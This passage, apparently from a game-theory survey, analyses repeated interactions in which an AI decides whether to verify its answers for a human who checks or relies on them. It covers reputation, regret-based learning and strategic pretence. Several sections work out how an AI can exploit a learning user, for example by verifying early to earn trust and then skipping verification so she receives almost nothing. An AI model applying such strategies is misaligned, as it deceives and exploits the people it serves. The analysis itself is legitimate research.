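To explain the differences, Shachat and Swarthout fitted a model in which each student forms a noisy belief from past rounds and gives older rounds less weight. The median estimated discount factor is about 0.85 per round in both roles, so all past rounds together carry as much weight as about seven recent ones. People who learn this way never become fully informed, so the inferability gap stops shrinking. The calculation with ten observed answers may therefore be a better guide to a long relationship than the one for an informed human.

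*Man versus Nash* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2011) also bears on the rule for ties. People played against a computer that used its equilibrium mix, which leaves the human indifferent in a zero-sum game like matching pennies. Only a minority played their own equilibrium strategy. In the zero-sum game, more of them were best described as choosing both actions equally often. An AI that verifies exactly one answer in three also leaves the human indifferent. If she then relied half the time, the AI would earn 2.67, one point less than its commitment value.

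### Planning for the worst estimate

A developer can also prepare for bad estimates directly, as Pita and others did in a 2010 paper on people's limited observations and bounded rationality. As Karabag and colleagues describe this approach, the leader considers a set of policies that the follower might believe it has and maximises its own worst-case payoff. In the checking game, if the human's estimate could be off by up to 0.2, the AI would verify slightly more than 53% of the time and be certain to earn just under 3.47. Karabag and colleagues instead average over the possible samples, which requires a more exact model of how the human learns but does not give up payoff to guard against very unlikely errors.

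Pita and others also draw on anchoring theory, in which people's probability estimates lean towards treating every option as equally likely. A leader can exploit this error because it is predictable. Suppose the human's estimate in the checking game always lies halfway between the AI's true rate and one half. An AI that verifies just over one answer in six then appears to verify just over one in three, so she relies on the AI. The AI earns almost 3.83, more than its commitment value, while she gets about 0.5, half of what checking would give her. A human who is still learning therefore benefits from the AI's need to be understood only if her estimates could be too high or too low.

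### Doubt about the type of AI

The human may begin by believing that the developer has probably left the AI free to choose in every round, with a small chance that the developer has locked it into always verifying. Game theorists call these possibilities the AI's types, and a player's reputation is what the other players believe about its type.

The idea came from a puzzle about backward induction. Wolitzky's (2024) lecture notes, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, describe a chain store that faces a known number of possible competitors, one after another. Fighting a competitor lowers the store's payoff in that round, so by backward induction it would never fight. But if competitors think there is even a small chance that the store always fights, they stay out until near the end, because a store that is free to choose would fight to protect its reputation.

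Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player whose opponents each play one round after seeing what happened in earlier rounds. The long-lived player has a single action to which it would most like to commit. They proved that if the opponents give any positive probability to a type that always takes this action, then a patient enough long-lived player earns at least almost as much in every Nash equilibrium as it would from the commitment. A myopic human, who maximises only her payoff in the present round, behaves in the same way as these opponents.

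In the checking game, for example, suppose the human starts with a 1% belief that the AI is committed to verifying, and sees after every round whether it verified. Suppose also that the AI verifies every time, whether or not it is committed to doing so.

1. Let μ be her current belief that the AI is locked, and *P* the total probability she gives to verification in this round. *P* also includes the chance that an AI that is free to choose will verify.
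2. She checks only if *P* is at most 1/3.
3. When she then sees that the AI did verify, Bayes' rule changes her belief to μ/*P*, which is at least three times μ.
4. In rounds where she relies, seeing verification cannot lower her belief, since *P* is never more than 1.
5. Starting from 1%, four checks raise her belief to at least 81%. A fifth would have to raise it above 100%, which is impossible.

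She therefore checks at most four times, though not necessarily in the first four rounds. The AI earns 1 when she checks and 3 when she doesn't, so over 100 rounds it averages at least (4 × 1 + 96 × 3)/100 = 2.92. An AI that is free to choose can always imitate a locked one, so it averages at least 2.92 in every equilibrium. If she were certain that the AI was free to choose, and both knew that play would end after 100 rounds, the AI would average 2.

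In general, she checks at most log μ₀ / log(1/3) times, where μ₀ is her initial belief. If that belief is one in a million, she checks at most 12 times, and the AI still averages at least 2.76 over 100 rounds. The more patient the AI is, the less the early checks reduce its average payoff. The result also narrows the range of outcomes that the folk theorems allow, because it excludes every equilibrium in which a patient AI earns much less than 3.

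Wolitzky points out that the human only has to come to expect verification, even if she never becomes convinced that the AI is locked. She may expect it because she thinks an AI that is free to choose has reason to protect its reputation.

### Reputations for random policies

A later extension of the theorem covers types that use random policies and opponents who see only noisy signals. If the human gives some probability to a type that verifies half its answers, a patient AI can obtain nearly 3.5, the value of this commitment, by imitating that type. But because the policy is random, she needs much longer to recognise it.

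Wolitzky mentions a proof by Gossner that limits the total error in the human's predictions. Applied to the checking game with a 1% initial belief in a type that verifies with probability *p*, the method limits the expected number of checks to ln 100 / *D*, where

*D* = *p* ln(3*p*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1.5(1 − *p*)).

*D* measures how quickly the evidence separates this type from an AI that verifies one answer in three. The table gives the resulting guarantees. A dash means the guarantee is below 2, which the AI can get anyway by always skipping.

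| Type imitated | Most checks to expect | Guaranteed average, 100 rounds | Guaranteed average, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always verifies** | 4 | 2.92 | 2.99 |
| **Verifies 65%** | 22 | 2.91 | 3.31 |
| **Verifies 50%** | 78 | – | 3.34 |
| **Verifies 34%** | about 46,000 | – | – |

This is the same trade-off as in the inferability gap. A random policy close to the threshold is worth more once the human understands it, but even after 1,000 rounds she may have too little evidence to infer it. If the relationship is short, the AI does better with a policy she can recognise quickly.

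### What the human has to see

The theorem applies only if the human can observe the AI's actions. Levine and Fudenberg note that it has to be modified when different policies of the long-lived player can look the same to its opponents. Suppose the human in the checking game can learn whether an answer was verified only by relying on it, because an unverified answer sometimes causes trouble later. If she checks, she uses her own result and learns nothing about the AI. Then there is an equilibrium in which she always checks and an AI that is free to choose always skips verification. Verifying would lower the AI's payoff without improving its reputation, and her 1% belief never changes.

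The human must also care only about the present round. A human who looks further ahead might suspect that the AI verifies its answers only while she is checking them and would stop once she began to rely on it. As long as she keeps checking, no number of verified answers can disprove this. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* derives a guarantee for two long-lived players that is generally lower than the one against short-lived opponents.

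### Why reputations fade

If the human sees the AI's actions only imperfectly, the AI cannot forever keep a reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew its type. Verification in the checking game is behaviour of this kind. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves this result, assuming that every signal can follow every action and that the human can learn from enough signals how often the AI takes each action. Under these conditions, if the AI is free to choose, the human's belief that it is locked falls to zero in the long run, with probability one.

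Suppose the AI has verified for so long that the human expects it to continue. One bad signal hardly changes her belief, since she attributes it to an error in the signal. The AI can therefore gain 1 by skipping now and lose almost nothing later. But if it keeps skipping in later rounds for the same reason, the frequency of bad signals gradually changes until she works out which type of AI she is facing.

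This does not contradict the guarantee for patient players, which concerns the AI's average payoff from the start. A sufficiently patient AI earns most of that payoff before its reputation fades. Cripps and colleagues hold the AI's patience fixed and study what happens eventually. A developer planning a product's first years might care mainly about the average, while someone who starts using an old system is closer to the situation Cripps and colleagues study.

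If the human sees every action perfectly, a reputation for always verifying can last, because a single skip would prove that the AI was not locked. A reputation for a random policy fades even when the human sees everything. If the locked type verifies three quarters of its answers, for example, one skipped answer doesn't prove that the AI is free to choose, so a free AI can skip slightly more often than the locked type would. Reputation alone therefore cannot permanently sustain the random commitments that would give an AI the highest payoff.

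*The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) describes a different weakness, which can remove the benefit from the start. Suppose a mark after each round is good 80% of the time if the AI verified and 40% if it skipped. If the human knows that the AI is free to choose, a patient AI can earn at most 3 − 0.2/0.4 = 2.5 in equilibrium, because she must sometimes respond to bad marks that follow verified answers. If she instead gives some probability to a locked type and understands the marks correctly, the AI is guaranteed almost 3.

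Now suppose she wrongly believes that a locked AI would get good marks 81% of the time, when an AI that always verifies gets them 80% of the time. The record then fits an AI that is free to choose but happens to verify slightly better than it fits a locked one, and over many rounds this small difference becomes decisive. Vong proves that a patient AI then earns at most 2.5 in every equilibrium, and that this holds however small the human's error is, as long as the error makes the free AI the better explanation. The reputation effect survives if she considers at least one version of the locked type that fits the record. If people expect even slightly too much of a "committed" AI, it could therefore gain nothing from its good behaviour.

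Reputations can last if something keeps renewing the human's doubt. Wolitzky describes models in which the long-lived player's type occasionally changes at random, so even a long record never settles what type the player is. Updates to an AI could have this effect if each one might lock or unlock verification. In other models, opponents see only a limited part of the past. The long-lived player then builds up a clean record, exploits it, and starts again once opponents can no longer see the exploitation. If an AI's users had short memories, the AI would still have an incentive to behave well for a time, but it could also take advantage of them repeatedly.

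## A human who adjusts by trial and error

A human can respond to an AI without estimating how often it verifies. She can keep track of how well relying and checking have worked and do more of whichever has worked better. Researchers usually judge such learning by regret, which compares what a learner earned with what she could have earned by acting differently. If the human has low regret, the AI can earn roughly its commitment value, and against some low-regret learners it can earn more.

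### Regret and kinds of learner

Suppose the AI takes action *x*ₜ in round *t* and the human takes action *y*ₜ. After *T* rounds, her regret is

max over *y* of [ sum over *t* of *V*(*x*ₜ, *y*) ] − sum over *t* of *V*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ).

The first term is what her best single action would have earned against the same AI actions. For example, if the AI verifies 60 of 100 answers and she checks them all, she earns 100. If she had always relied instead, she would have earned 180, so her regret is 80.

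A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the AI does. If her regret is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000 rounds, her regret per round has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01.

A mean-based learner nearly always takes the action that would have done best on average so far. If the AI verified 30 of the first 60 answers, always relying would have earned 90 and always checking 60, so the learner relies. One common mean-based algorithm is multiplicative weights, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(η × the action's total payoff so far). With η = 0.1 and a lead of 30, relying is about 20 times as likely as checking.

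Swap regret is calculated separately for each action, over the rounds in which the learner took it, and then summed. If the human relied on 50 answers and the AI had verified only 10 of them, she earned 30 in those rounds. Checking would have earned her 50, so those rounds add 20 to her swap regret. A learner has no swap regret if the sum over all her actions grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

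Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) point out in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a no-regret learner with only two actions also has no swap regret. If she replaced every check with relying, she would rely in every round, and ordinary regret already compares her play with that fixed policy. With three or more actions, she can have no regret but still have swap regret.

### What the AI can secure with a fixed policy

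Deng and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, a player facing a no-regret learner can earn an average payoff arbitrarily close to its commitment value. The player only has to repeat one policy, chosen so that the learner strictly prefers the desired response.

In the checking game, suppose the AI verifies with a probability *p* slightly above one third. Relying then earns the human 3*p* − 1 more on average than checking, so each check adds that amount to her regret. If her total regret is *R*, she has checked at most about *R*/(3*p* − 1) times.

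Suppose her regret is 100 over 10,000 rounds. If the AI verifies 40% of its answers, she checks at most 500 times, and the AI averages at least 3.5. If her regret is 1,000 over a million rounds, the AI can lower its verification rate to 36%. She then checks at most 12,500 times, and the AI averages at least 3.615, close to its commitment value of 11/3.

For this, the AI has to know the human's payoffs but not her learning algorithm. The proof also assumes that, for each of her actions, no mixture of her other actions always does at least as well. Without this assumption, she could check forever without regret, for example if she gets 1 in every cell of the checking game.

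### Verifying first and skipping later

The AI could also change its behaviour over time to exploit the way she learns. Suppose it plays 300 rounds with a mean-based human, verifying its answers in the first 100 and skipping verification in the rest. Each verified answer raises relying's lead over checking by 2, and each unverified answer lowers it by 1. The lead climbs to 200 and returns to zero only after the last round. She therefore relies in every round except the first, when she has no experience, and perhaps a few near the end, when the two actions are almost level.

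| Rounds | AI | Human | AI's payoff per round | Human's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1–100** | verifies | relies | 3 | 3 |
| **101–300** | skips | relies | 4 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | 11/3 | 1 |

The AI earns its commitment value, and Deng and colleagues prove that it cannot earn more against any no-regret learner with two actions. In the checking game, the AI must have verified at least about a third of the answers the human relied on, because otherwise she would have earned more by always checking. The AI therefore averages at most 4 − 1/3 when she relies and at most 2 when she checks.

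The plan still has an advantage over verifying one answer in three at random. It gives the human a clear reason to rely until almost the end, while random verification leaves her close to indifferent, so she often checks. However, the plan requires knowing when the end will come. If the human leaves after 150 rounds, the AI has averaged only 3.33 and she has averaged 2. If she stays beyond round 300 and the AI keeps skipping, she starts to check.

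### A game where the AI can do better

With three actions, a mean-based learner can lose more. Deng and colleagues construct the following game, with the AI's payoff listed first. The entry 0.01 stands for a small positive number, which in their proof depends on how closely the learner follows past averages.

| | Human: Left | Human: Middle | Human: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI: Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
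| **AI: Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The AI's commitment value is 0. It would benefit from playing Bottom while the human plays Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, her best response is Middle and the AI gets −2. If it commits to Bottom at most half the time, none of her responses gives it more than 0 on average.

Now suppose the AI plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The table shows the total each of the human's actions would have earned by a given point, and which action a mean-based human chooses next.

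| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **500** | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| **505** | 0 | −495 | 0 | Left or Right |
| **510** | −5 | −490 | 0 | Right |
| **999** | −494 | −1 | 0 | Right |

During the first half she plays Left and the AI earns about 0. After the switch, Left soon falls behind, and she moves to Right. Middle is now her best response, but making up its large losses from the first half takes the whole second half. The AI earns 2 in almost every round of the second half, so it averages about 1 per round overall.

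The human's ordinary regret is close to zero. She earned about 0 in total, and she would have earned about the same by always playing Middle or always playing Right. Always playing Left would have lost her 495. But in each of the nearly 500 rounds when she played Right, Middle would have earned her 1, so her swap regret is almost 500.

### How low swap regret protects the learner

A human without swap regret would have moved to Middle, and Deng and colleagues prove that such learners never let the other player average more than its commitment value in the long run. The reasoning goes as follows:

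1. Take all the rounds in which the human chose some action *b*, and average the AI's actions over them. The result is a random policy.
2. Since she has no swap regret, *b* is a best response to that policy, or her mistakes are too few to matter in the long run.
3. The AI's average payoff in those rounds is therefore what it would have earned by committing to that policy, which cannot exceed its commitment value.
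4. The same is true for each of her actions, so it is true overall.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. If an algorithm can end up with swap regret *R*, there is a game in which the other player earns *R*/2 more in total than its commitment value. A standard method builds low-swap-regret algorithms from ordinary no-regret algorithms.

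The protection limits what the AI can gain, but it doesn't guarantee the human a good outcome. In the 300-round example, she had no swap regret and still averaged only 1, the same as she would have averaged by always checking.

A learner can even benefit from being less well protected. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study an employer who pays a worker a share of the value of each success. In their example, a success is worth 1 and the worker has three options:

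- no effort, which costs nothing and never succeeds;
- moderate effort, which costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time;
- full effort, which costs 1/2 and always succeeds.

The best fixed contracts pay the worker a share of 1/3 for moderate effort or 2/3 for full effort, and either leaves the employer with 1/3 per round. Against a mean-based worker, the employer can instead pay slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the rounds and nothing after that. The worker makes full effort until the pay stops, then drops to moderate effort, which loses only 1/6 per round while full effort loses 1/2. Moderate effort would have earned just enough in the first half to stay ahead of no effort until the end. The employer therefore gets half a success per round for free in the second half. Overall, the employer averages 5/12 per round, a quarter more than with a fixed contract, and the worker ends with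 about nothing.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that when contracts pay the worker a simple share of the outcome, the employer's best plan is to pay at first and then stop. In some of these problems the worker also does better than under the best fixed contract, and there is no limit on how much better. They also find that the employer's advantage shrinks if it doesn't know how long the relationship will last. A developer who can't predict when a user will leave has the same difficulty.

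### Private information

The human may know something relevant that the AI doesn't, such as how much depends on today's question. Mansour and colleagues model this as a private type drawn at random each round. They show that a learner who runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type can still lose out to an opponent that changes its policy.

A commitment is a single policy to which every type responds. With separate algorithms, however, the human's response for important questions fits the AI's average behaviour over one set of rounds, and her response for routine questions fits its average over another. The AI may gain more from this combination than from any single policy.

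Mansour and colleagues therefore define polytope swap regret, which is measured over whole plans that assign an action to each type. Keeping this regret low is enough to prevent the AI from getting more than its commitment value, and they conjecture that it is also necessary. Their algorithm's running time depends on the number of plans. With two actions, there are 4 plans for two types and 1,024 for ten.

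### Several learners

An AI's guarantee can fail when the AI faces several learners whose payoffs depend on one another. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows this for the reverse case, where a human faces several learning algorithms, but the mathematics is the same whichever side is human.

In one of D'Andrea's examples, two learners each get 1 if they coordinate and 0 if they don't. They can coordinate in two ways, one of which gives a third player 1 and the other 0. If the learners start by coordinating in the second way, neither has any regret about staying there. The third player then gets 0 forever, although its commitment value is 1 if the learners break ties in its favour.

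The third player can get less than its commitment value even when that value assumes the learners choose the equilibrium that is worst for it. In another example, this value is 0, but two no-regret learners can fall into a three-round cycle that gives the third player 0, 0 and −1, an average of −1/3. The third player can secure a lower value, which assumes the worst correlated equilibrium among the learners. This result requires learners who also have no regret about replacing any one of their actions with another.

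### Calibrated forecasts

Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023), in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, consider a follower who forecasts the leader's policy in each round and plays a best response to the forecast. They assume only that her forecasts are calibrated. In the checking game, this means the AI verifies about 60% of the time in the rounds where she predicts a 60% chance of verification.

They prove that the leader's long-run average payoff then cannot exceed its commitment value, and that the leader can reach this value even if it has to learn the follower's payoffs from her responses. The leader can therefore do as well as in an ordinary Stackelberg game, although both players know less.

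A forecast can be calibrated over a whole interaction and still be misleading for long stretches. In the 300-round example, a human who always predicted one third would have been right on average. Haghtalab and colleagues also design forecasts that stay calibrated over every sufficiently long interval. A human who used them would soon notice that the AI had stopped verifying. These forecasts can also help the leader, which can find its best commitment sooner if the follower adjusts quickly.

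### How hard the best exploitation is to compute

To exploit a mean-based learner as fully as possible, the AI has to plan how each of its actions will change her later choices. Deng and colleagues describe this as steering a point whose coordinates are the total payoffs of her actions. In the checking game, the AI only needs to track the difference between the total payoffs of relying and checking. The problem is much harder with many actions, and they left it open.

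Three later papers show that no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt:

- Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, proved the first such result, for a learner who always takes the action with the best record. Their proof shows only that it is hard to tell whether the best total is *T* or at most *T* − 1, a difference that hardly matters over many rounds. The algorithm they studied is also not a no-regret algorithm.
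- Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, extended the result to multiplicative weights, which does have no regret. They showed that any efficient method must, in some games, fall short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round.
- Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved the same for a much wider class of mean-based learners. The planner in their model may randomise in every round, while the plan it has to match uses only single actions, and the problem is still hard.

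The last proof uses the problem of finding a large set of points in a network, no two of which are connected. In the game that Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis construct, the planner must prepare a point before it can collect a reward from it. If the planner prepares two connected points, the learner responds in other ways that limit the reward. A plan that earns nearly the maximum would therefore reveal a large set of unconnected points.

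These results offer people little protection in practice because they concern the best plan in the hardest games, and a planner can gain a lot from a plan that is only good. The plans in the game of Deng and colleagues and in the employment example each change course only once. Assos and colleagues mention an efficient method for games in which each player has two actions. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in zero-sum games, simply choosing the best action against the learner's current behaviour comes within the learner's regret of the best possible payoff.

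### When both sides learn

So far the AI has usually known the human's payoffs. If it doesn't, a mean-based human is hard to learn about because she is slow to forget. Suppose an AI has verified the first 1,000 answers, and its developer wants to see how the human would respond to a verification rate of one third. The AI would have to skip verification 2,000 times before her average fell that far.

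*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) cites a proof that finding the commitment value in this way can take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of the learner's actions. The paper proposes a more modest aim, which is to find a policy that no small change would noticeably improve. Under assumptions that exclude unusual games, its method finds such a policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game but exponentially with the precision required.

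Such a policy may be much worse than the best commitment. In the checking game, a developer who started with an AI that always skips and tried only small changes could stop at 2 and never discover that 11/3 was possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that this problem does not arise in a common class of security games, where every local optimum gives the leader as much as the global one.

*Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where neither player knows its own payoffs at first. In each round the leader acts, the follower sees the action and responds, and each player observes only its own noisy payoff. In one example, a chat session, the human leads by choosing a prompt and the chatbot follows with a reply.

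Jagadeesan, Donahue and colleagues prove that no pair of learning algorithms can guarantee both players their Stackelberg equilibrium payoffs, even approximately. Their slides for a talk on the paper (2024) illustrate this with two games that differ in one entry. The leader's payoff comes first in each entry, and δ is a tiny positive number.

| | Follower: *b*₁ | Follower: *b*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: *a*₁** | 0.6, δ | 0.2, 0 in game A; 0.2, 2δ in game B |
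| **Leader: *a*₂** | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

In game A, the follower's best response to *a*₁ is *b*₁, so the leader chooses *a*₁ and the payoffs are 0.6 for the leader and δ for the follower. In game B, the follower would respond to *a*₁ with *b*₂, so the leader chooses *a*₂ and the payoffs are 0.5 and 0.6. If δ is small enough, the players cannot tell the games apart from noisy payoffs and have to behave the same way in both. The follower then falls far short in game B if the leader mostly plays *a*₁, and the leader falls short in game A if it mostly plays *a*₂.

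Donahue and colleagues therefore measure each player against a lower target, which allows for small mistakes by the other. Players can miss even this target if both use a standard method that tries every action for a while and then settles on the one that looked best. In an example from the slides, the leader's better action is worth 0.6 once the follower responds well, and its other action is worth 0.5. But while the follower is still experimenting, the two actions appear to be worth 0.4 and 0.45 respectively, so the leader settles on the worse one and both players lose out.

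The leader can fix this by ignoring what it observed while the follower was experimenting. Both players' total shortfall from the lower target then grows roughly in proportion to *T*^(2/3), and no pair of algorithms can guarantee a slower rate. If the players agree about which outcomes differ substantially, even when they disagree about which is better, they can reach the original Stackelberg payoffs with a shortfall of order √*T*. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the shortfall would be 10,000 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

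### Whether people learn this way

People may not learn in any of the ways that all these results assume. Guruganesh and colleagues say that people's behaviour in repeated strategic interactions tends to be consistent with no-regret learning, and cite two earlier studies. Assos and colleagues give the example of bidders in repeated online auctions, but those bidders use learning algorithms, so they are a poor guide to how someone with an AI assistant adjusts her own habits.

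In Shachat and Swarthout's experiment, which is closer to the checking game, most students exploited a computer's policy only if it was well away from the threshold. Those who failed to exploit it near the threshold could still have been no-regret learners, because mistakes there lower the payoff very little. Typical guarantees allow a regret of order √(*T* log *N*) over *T* rounds with *N* actions. In the checking game, with a constant of 1 and payoffs between 0 and 3, that is about 35 over 200 rounds. If the AI verified 40% of its answers, a human could check about 175 of the 200 and still satisfy the guarantee. No-regret learning therefore predicts little about how humans behave in relationships of that length.

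The evidence that people give more weight to recent rounds is a stronger reason for doubt. With the median discount factor of 0.85 that Shachat and Swarthout estimated, a human in the 300-round example would start to check after seven unverified answers in a row. In the game of Deng and colleagues, she would play Right for only four rounds before moving to Middle. The exploitation of mean-based learners depends on a long memory that weighs all experience equally, so an AI that tried it on people might gain much less than the theory suggests. But people with short memories may also keep making mistakes against a fixed random policy, in which case the AI cannot count on its commitment value either. (Models fitted to people's choices can describe this kind of learning more precisely.)

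Haghtalab and colleagues criticise models that assume a particular learning algorithm, because details as small as its step size can greatly change the leader's payoff. They instead assume calibrated forecasts, which covers many algorithms, but a typical user's expectations of an AI may not be calibrated.

Regret also leaves out how the AI reacts to the human, a limitation Assos and colleagues mention in their 2025 paper. The adaptive AI described earlier verifies after each round in which the human checks and skips verification after each round in which she relies on it. If she always checks, she earns 1 per round and has a regret of almost 2 per round, since relying on the same verified answers would have earned her 3. Yet if she had always relied, the AI would have stopped verifying and she would have earned almost nothing. Unlike a learner who only minimises regret, the participants in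 the study by Chasnov and colleagues seem to have taken a fast machine's reactions into account.

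## A human who looks ahead and shapes the AI's behaviour

The learners in the last section respond only to what the AI has already done. A human who realises that the AI is learning from her can also choose her actions to influence what it learns.

A myopic human considers only the present round. A forward-looking human maximises

*V*₁ + γ*V*₂ + γ²*V*₃ + …,

where *V*ₜ is her payoff in round *t* and γ is now her own discount factor. Against a fixed policy that both of them know, the two behave alike. They differ only if today's action can change what the AI does later.

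In the checking game, the human gains nothing by leading a fast-adapting AI. But she can gain if the AI can commit to a verification rate and has to infer her payoffs from her behaviour. In effect, she moves first by deciding which payoffs to act out, and the AI then chooses the best commitment for the payoffs it has inferred.

### Acting harder to convince

Suppose the developer tries a series of verification rates, announcing each one and keeping to it, and notes whether the human relies on the AI at each rate. If the human is myopic, the developer finds the threshold of one third and commits the AI to it. The AI then earns its commitment value of 11/3, and the human earns 1.

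A forward-looking human could instead rely on the AI only when it verifies at least 80% of its answers, as if checking were worth 2.4 to her rather than 1. The developer then finds a threshold of 0.8 and commits the AI to that rate. She relies and earns 2.4, while the AI earns 4 − 0.8 = 3.2. The AI accepts this rate because, on the evidence it has, she would check at any lower one, and it can earn at most 2 from a human who checks.

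She could ask for even more by relying on the AI only if it verified everything. The AI would still earn 3 by complying, and she would also earn 3.

But while the developer is testing rates between one third and 0.8, she has to check even though relying would give her a higher payoff. At a rate of *p* she gives up 3*p* − 1 per round, which is 0.8 at a rate of 0.6 and approaches 1.4 as the rate nears 0.8. Suppose the developer tests a rate of 0.6 for ten rounds, then lowers it to one third if she relied and raises it to 0.8 if she checked. By pretending, she loses 8 during the test and gains 1.4 in every round after it, so she is ahead from the sixth round after the test. If she expects to stop using the AI before then, she should rely.

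The pretence also works only if the AI can commit, since an uncommitted AI would skip verification however demanding she had seemed.

### How far a pretence can go

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) study this behaviour in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, where a follower consistently acts as if he had different payoffs. In their example, a ranger service can patrol only one of two conservation areas at a time, and a poacher attacks one of them. A successful attack on the first area is worth 3 to him when prices are high and 1 when they are normal. If he behaves truthfully when prices are high, the service learns to patrol the first area three quarters of the time, and it earns 0.5 on average while he earns nothing. If he instead acts as though prices were normal, the service divides its patrols evenly, its payoff falls to 0 and his rises to 1.

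Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, work out exactly which outcomes a follower can bring about in this way. The answer depends on the leader's maximin value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. A follower can induce an outcome if and only if it gives the leader at least this value:

- If the outcome gave the leader less, the leader would do better with the policy that guarantees the maximin value, so no pretence could make it choose anything worse.
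- If the outcome gives the leader at least that much, the follower can respond to every other policy in the way that hurts the leader most. The leader then has no reason to choose another policy.

In the checking game, the AI's maximin value is 2, which it gets by always skipping. If the human relies on the AI, it gets at least 3 at any verification rate, so she can induce whichever rate she likes.

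Threats of this kind might look suspicious. For example, if a human relied on an AI when it verified 80% of its answers but checked the answers herself when it verified 75% or 85%, no fixed payoffs could explain her behaviour. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can induce every outcome that satisfies their condition without such odd behaviour, by acting consistently on some set of false payoffs. A computer can find suitable payoffs in polynomial time. If several commitments would be equally good for the leader under those payoffs, the follower can adjust the payoffs so that only one commitment is best, at an arbitrarily small loss to herself.

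The follower can gain a lot this way. In another of their examples, a truthful follower earns α, the value of a safe option, and the leader earns 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the follower gets 0.1 and the leader 0.9. If the follower behaves as if the safe option were worth 0.99, the follower gets 0.99 and the leader 0.01.

Pretending can help both players. Gan and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the leader commits to a single action and believes the follower would cooperate in return, it cooperates. The follower must then cooperate as well to keep up the pretence, so each gets −1 instead of −2. In the checking game, part of the human's gain is the AI's loss, although their combined payoff is 5.6 at a verification rate of 0.8, compared with about 4.67 at one third.

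### Finding out what to ask for

In the checking game, the human can demand full verification without knowing the AI's payoffs, because the AI will agree to any rate. Suppose instead that verifying lowered the AI's payoff by 2.5. If it verified at rate *p* and the human relied on it, it would earn 4 − 2.5*p*. When *p* is above 0.8, this is less than the 2 it can get by skipping. If the human insisted on 90%, the AI would always skip and she would earn 1, whereas she would earn 2.4 by insisting on 80%.

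A human who doesn't know the AI's payoffs could find this limit by experiment. She might open several accounts, pretend to have a different threshold on each, and see which thresholds the AI meets. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* proves that a follower who initially knows nothing about the leader's payoffs can find her best pretence in polynomial time and with polynomially many experiments. Keeping the AI's objective secret is therefore not a reliable defence.

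In that model, the leader treats each pretence as a new follower and immediately plays its best commitment against it. A real AI would have to learn each account's apparent preferences over many rounds, which would make the experiments much slower. The theorem also requires that the follower can ask about a particular equilibrium when a pretence leads to several. But the problem extends beyond games with a single decision each. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) shows that followers can also compute their best pretence efficiently in games where players take turns along a tree of moves.

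Learning a follower's payoffs can be hard even if the follower doesn't misrepresent them. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who meets a truthful follower of a randomly drawn type in each round and knows neither the types' payoffs nor how common each type is. If the leader sees only the followers' actions, its losses in the worst games grow exponentially with the number of digits needed to write down the followers' payoffs. In these games, only a tiny range of commitments earns the leader anything, and the followers' responses outside that range don't reveal where it is. If the leader also learns each follower's type after the round, its total loss over *T* rounds grows only roughly in proportion to √*T*.

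Worst cases may be a poor guide to typical games. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions* (2025) considers a leader who doesn't know the game and a strategic follower who does. It finds that the leader can learn effectively in most games, but not all.

### Offers that make pretending pointless

An AI that expects people to pretend can commit in advance to how it will treat each kind of behaviour. Gan and colleagues call this a policy, which assigns a commitment to every apparent type. In the poaching example, the service can patrol the first area slightly more than half the time when prices seem normal, so that a poacher who really faces normal prices prefers the second area. A poacher who is only pretending would have to attack the second area too, which is worse for him than behaving truthfully. The service loses 0.005 on average when prices are normal but recovers its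 0.5 when they are high.

The checking game gives an example of such a menu. Suppose checking is worth 2.4 to some users and 1 to the rest, the ordinary users, who could imitate the first group. If the AI verifies 80% of its answers for everyone, it earns 3.2 from each user. It could instead verify one answer in three for users who rely on it when it verifies at that rate, and none for users who don't. It would then earn 11/3 from each ordinary user, who would gain nothing by pretending, and 2 from each of the others. This menu is better for the AI if more than 72% of its users are ordinary.

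But this works only if the AI can commit to it. With a particular user who seems demanding, the AI would earn 3.2 by giving in and only 2 by standing firm. If users expect it to give in, they will pretend to be demanding.

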